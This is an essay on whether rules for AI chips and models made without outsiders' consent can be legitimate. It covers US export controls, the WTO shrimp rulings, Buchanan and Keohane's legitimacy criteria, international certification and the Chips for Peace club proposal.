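Outsiders can gain some control over a decision by having the right to consent to it or by taking part in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can barely control. Fung and Gray point out that democracies organised by territory give affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests. For example, a Malaysian engineer who loses a job because of an American licence decision cannot vote against the officials responsible.

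It is hard to say who is affected by a decision. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin notes that even the simpler rule of giving a vote to everyone a law binds would include some foreigners. Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects raises a further problem, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote.

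For example, BIS might have to choose between licence requirements for Malaysia and for Kenya. If it chose Malaysia, the decision would barely affect Kenyans, even though they had a great deal at stake while both options were open. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the available options might affect, which for many decisions means nearly the whole world. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets a vote, although there should be limits on what they can vote about.

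A world vote on chip licences would have its own problems. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the conditions for global democracy do not exist, because no worldwide public regularly debates common problems and many states are not themselves democratic. Votes would also have to reflect unequal stakes. A country with a hundred planned data centres has more to lose from a chip rule than a country with none, but the country with none may be more vulnerable to a cyberattack.

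Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, says that a system of voluntary agreements handles unequal stakes better than global democracy, because states can decide whether to join. This argument is good for trade but less helpful for AI risk, because a country that stays out of an AI agreement can still suffer from an attack or accident that begins elsewhere.

The all-affected principle therefore applies to having no rule as well as to imposing one, since both affect people who had no part in the decision. If American officials owe Malaysians a say before restricting chips, they also owe Kenyans a say before allowing an American company to release a dangerous model, and Malaysia owes its neighbours a say before letting a data centre train one. Kenyans who use Firefox did not agree to the release of GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that can attack their browser.

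A country that counts only harm to its own citizens can ignore most of a global risk. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, spread evenly around the world. The expected number of deaths is 100. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so about four of these deaths would be in the United States and 96 elsewhere. A legislature that considers only its own voters will weigh all the domestic benefits of the release against 4 percent of the harm. Foreigners then have good reason to want a stricter American rule, even one they did not write.

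Some theorists prefer a narrower principle that gives a say only to people whom a rule coerces. It would include a Malaysian company that needs a licence, but not a Kenyan endangered by a carelessly released AI model, because the rule doesn't require the Kenyan to do anything. It would be strange for a theory of AI governance to ignore the risk of disaster when it considers lost sales.

This argument supports restrictions only if they reduce the risk to outsiders. A safety test protects people everywhere if it stops a developer from releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon. But a rule that moves the same chips from a Malaysian-owned building to an American-owned one may not protect anyone in Kenya. Even when a restriction reduces the risk, that does not mean the United States should decide alone how strict it must be.

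### Governing without consent

Powerful countries already govern many global problems without everyone's agreement. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014), a study of competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism, found that international law still depends largely on consent, but that governments increasingly avoid it by using informal or unilateral methods that are often strongly hierarchical. In finance, for example, the Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, writes standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short, including non-members. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

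Krisch was describing a trend, and a practice is not legitimate just because it is common. But given his findings, anyone who rejects all unilateral rules must either be willing to give up many existing ones or explain why AI is different.

The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued in 2000 for judging unilateral environmental measures case by case. Countries often cannot agree on effective joint action, so the alternative to acting alone may be doing nothing. Acting alone can also lead to an agreement later. Bodansky placed these measures on a spectrum from those that serve purely national policies to those that promote international norms. *Unilateral Corporate Regulation* similarly argues that large economies can solve or reduce some global problems by imposing their own rules on international companies.

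Both arguments apply to AI, since no international body can currently limit dangerous models. But a government that obstructs cooperation cannot fairly use the lack of it to justify acting alone. The United States opposes a UN role in governing AI. A UN body might have been too slow or weak anyway, but American officials would have a stronger claim to be acting out of necessity if they had tried harder to find partners.

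### Negotiating first: the shrimp case

The WTO has already considered how hard a country must try to negotiate before imposing a standard on others. A 1989 American law banned imports of shrimp caught by methods that could drown sea turtles. Exporting countries could avoid the ban by making their trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

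The United States lost on appeal. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (1998) accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but found that American officials had applied the law in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way:

- They had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others.
- They gave 14 countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt, and everyone else four months.
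- They required essentially the same programme as the American one, without asking whether it suited local conditions.
- They excluded some shrimp even when fishermen had used the right device, because the fishermen's country lacked a certificate.
- They gave countries no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

The United States then revised its procedure and joined negotiations in Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the American standard was still unilateral. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against Malaysia. It said the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement but did not have to succeed, since otherwise any country in the talks could veto the American measure. The measure would remain justified only while the United States kept negotiating in good faith. The United States could also require foreign programmes to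 be comparably effective, but not to be the same.

The rulings are a useful middle position between requiring consent and ignoring it. Under a similar test for chips, BIS would have to make comparable efforts to negotiate with the UAE and Malaysia, and accept a Malaysian permit system if it prevented diversion as effectively as an American licence. BIS would also have to give the five countries in the November rule time to adapt, unless it could show that delay was dangerous.

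The test is only an analogy and does not predict how a court would rule. The shrimp case concerned an environmental restriction on imports, whereas the United States would defend chip controls under the WTO's separate national security exception. The Appellate Body also stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

### Five tests for rules made without consent

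Buchanan and Keohane offer a more general standard. An institution should not persist in serious injustices such as violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and its conduct should match its stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions. The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

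Buchanan and Keohane designed the standard for international bodies such as the WTO, not for one country's export agency. Keohane later adapted it to places without strong governments or genuine democratic publics, so there is some precedent for extending it. Applying it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still generous, because unilateral rules start without the consent of other democracies, which Buchanan and Keohane normally expect.

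Combined with the shrimp rulings, the standard suggests five practical tests:

- **Benefit to outsiders:** Does the rule make people in excluded states safer than they would be under a realistic alternative?
- **Published reasons:** Can outsiders read why the rule exists and check the evidence?
- **Equal treatment:** Do similar companies and countries face similar conditions?
- **Review:** Can the people it harms get someone to reconsider the decision?
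- **Accountability:** Can anyone who represents outsiders judge the rule-makers and impose a cost on them for failing?

| Test | November rule on chips | June order on Claude models | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to outsiders | Possible, if it delays hostile uses; no safety duties for buyers | Doubtful, because models with similar abilities stayed available | Likely where a developer uses the same safeguards worldwide |
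| Published reasons | General reasons, but no evidence for each country | Brief statements; no technical assessment | Public text and drafts; developers' risk reports mostly private |
| Equal treatment | Poor: exempts American-owned data centres | Poor: approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 first | Good: same commitments for European and foreign signatories |
| Review | Public comments after it took effect; internal appeals against some decisions | No published procedure; a customer sued, then dropped the case | EU courts can review Commission decisions against a provider |
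| Accountability | To the president and Congress | To the president and Congress | To EU institutions and member states |

The EU code does best, partly because it was easier to make openly. The drafters had nine months, whereas American officials believed they faced an urgent threat in June. The code's main weakness is on benefits, since a danger confined to Kenya may not count as a systemic risk.

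EU law may also let foreign governments challenge EU decisions on AI in court. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that included restrictions on exports to it. Venezuela later lost on the merits, and a government would still have to show that an EU decision on AI directly concerned it. But the case shows that a court can hear an excluded state without giving it a veto. Such challenges are harder in the United States, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging government agencies.

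The November rule does better than the June order mainly because BIS published it with an explanation. The rule's clearest failure is its exemption for American owners.

The June order does worst, though the need for speed partly excuses it. If a model could immediately help thousands of people hack into hospitals, officials should not wait for comments from 193 governments. They could still publish their evidence afterwards, which the Commerce Department has not done.

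Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to someone selling a used car who will not let a mechanic inspect it. A sensible buyer assumes that something is wrong with the car. The comparison is a little unfair to security agencies, which have honest reasons for secrecy that a car dealer lacks. But an agency could show its evidence to a few trusted foreign experts, and if it refuses even that, suspicion is reasonable.

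Every rule-maker answers to someone, but accountability to outsiders is weak in all three columns. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank, which has answered mainly to its largest donors. More accountability to those donors would not help a borrower whose interests differ from theirs. Similarly, a congressional hearing might make BIS more careful about American exporters without helping Malaysian ones.

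### Notice, appeals and expiry dates

The least ambitious reforms would leave the United States and the EU in charge but change their procedures. BIS could publish a proposed rule, invite comments from foreign governments and answer them before the rule takes effect. However, advance notice would give smugglers time to stockpile. With 60 days' notice of a licence requirement, a company that planned to divert chips would order as many as possible before it took effect. A temporary freeze on large shipments during the comment period would reduce this problem, though it would also delay honest buyers.

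An appeal is more valuable if someone outside the agency decides it. The UN Security Council created a partial model in 2009, after people on its terrorism sanctions list complained that they had no way to clear their names. An independent ombudsperson now examines requests for removal from the Islamic State and al-Qaida list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee rejects it unanimously or a member refers the case to the Council. A similar reviewer for AI controls could examine classified evidence and tell Malaysia whether the evidence supported the decision.

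The reviewer would need governments to hand over that evidence, and they might refuse. A powerful state could also ignore the result. The Security Council's members accepted the ombudsperson partly because European courts had begun to strike down measures that enforced the list, but BIS faces no comparable pressure from courts.

Expiry dates would force officials to justify a control again after a fixed period. They suit AI because a model that is unusually dangerous now may be ordinary six months later. But renewal can become a formality. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. An expiry date works better if renewal requires new published evidence, and better still if someone other than the original agency has to approve it.

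### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution, an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. It would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Participating states would ban imports of goods that contained AI from uncertified countries or were made using it. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

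Their proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against those standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new flights to the United States. Malaysia failed in 2019 and regained its rating in 2022. As an ICAO member, Malaysia had some part in setting the standards and knew what it had to fix.

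With certification, countries seeking chips would be judged on their regulation instead of their loyalty. Malaysia could qualify by showing that its inspectors find missing servers and that its developers test dangerous models. If the United States still refused to sell, Malaysia could complain to an international body.

Whether this is fairer depends on who writes the standards. If the countries with the most AI companies write them, they may choose tests that their own regulators can already pass. A poor country might fail because it cannot afford specialist inspectors, even if nobody there is building a dangerous model. Trager and colleagues' system also leaves out military AI, where the most powerful states have the strongest reasons to avoid inspection. Agreeing on standards would also take years, while BIS can write a rule in weeks.

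A country that rejected the certification system would still feel its effects, because its exporters would lose customers. That pressure is deliberate, because without it a developer could move to the country with the least demanding rules. Certification therefore does not remove the problem of consent, although it would give more countries a part in making the rules.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a club of countries that would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and prevent non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The United States and its allies would use their control of the chip supply chain to support these commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons.

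This would fix two faults in the November rule. Members would have to make their own models safe, so an American company could not escape the standard because of its nationality. Countries without AI companies would also get something in return for accepting limits. For example, Kenya might receive computing time for its hospitals and universities, instead of only the promise of a safer world.

The promise to share is the easiest to break, because a club can refuse a licence in a day but may take years to build a data centre, and a new government may cancel the funding. Members could reduce this problem by paying into a fund before they restrict anyone's chips. They would also have to decide how much each recipient gets, and the largest donors would probably want the most influence.

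Clubs can claim the consent of their members, but not of the countries they leave out. Suppose 30 democracies in a club agree to withhold chips from a country that refuses to regulate its developers. Their agreement is better evidence of a shared danger than a decision by the United States alone, and it makes an exemption for one member's companies less likely. But it does not give them a right to rule the country outside, so they would have to justify the restriction by the danger it prevents. Their case would be stronger if that country could join on the same terms as everyone else. Even a government that is free to join may have to choose, as Malaysia does now, between accepting rules that others wrote and going without the chips.
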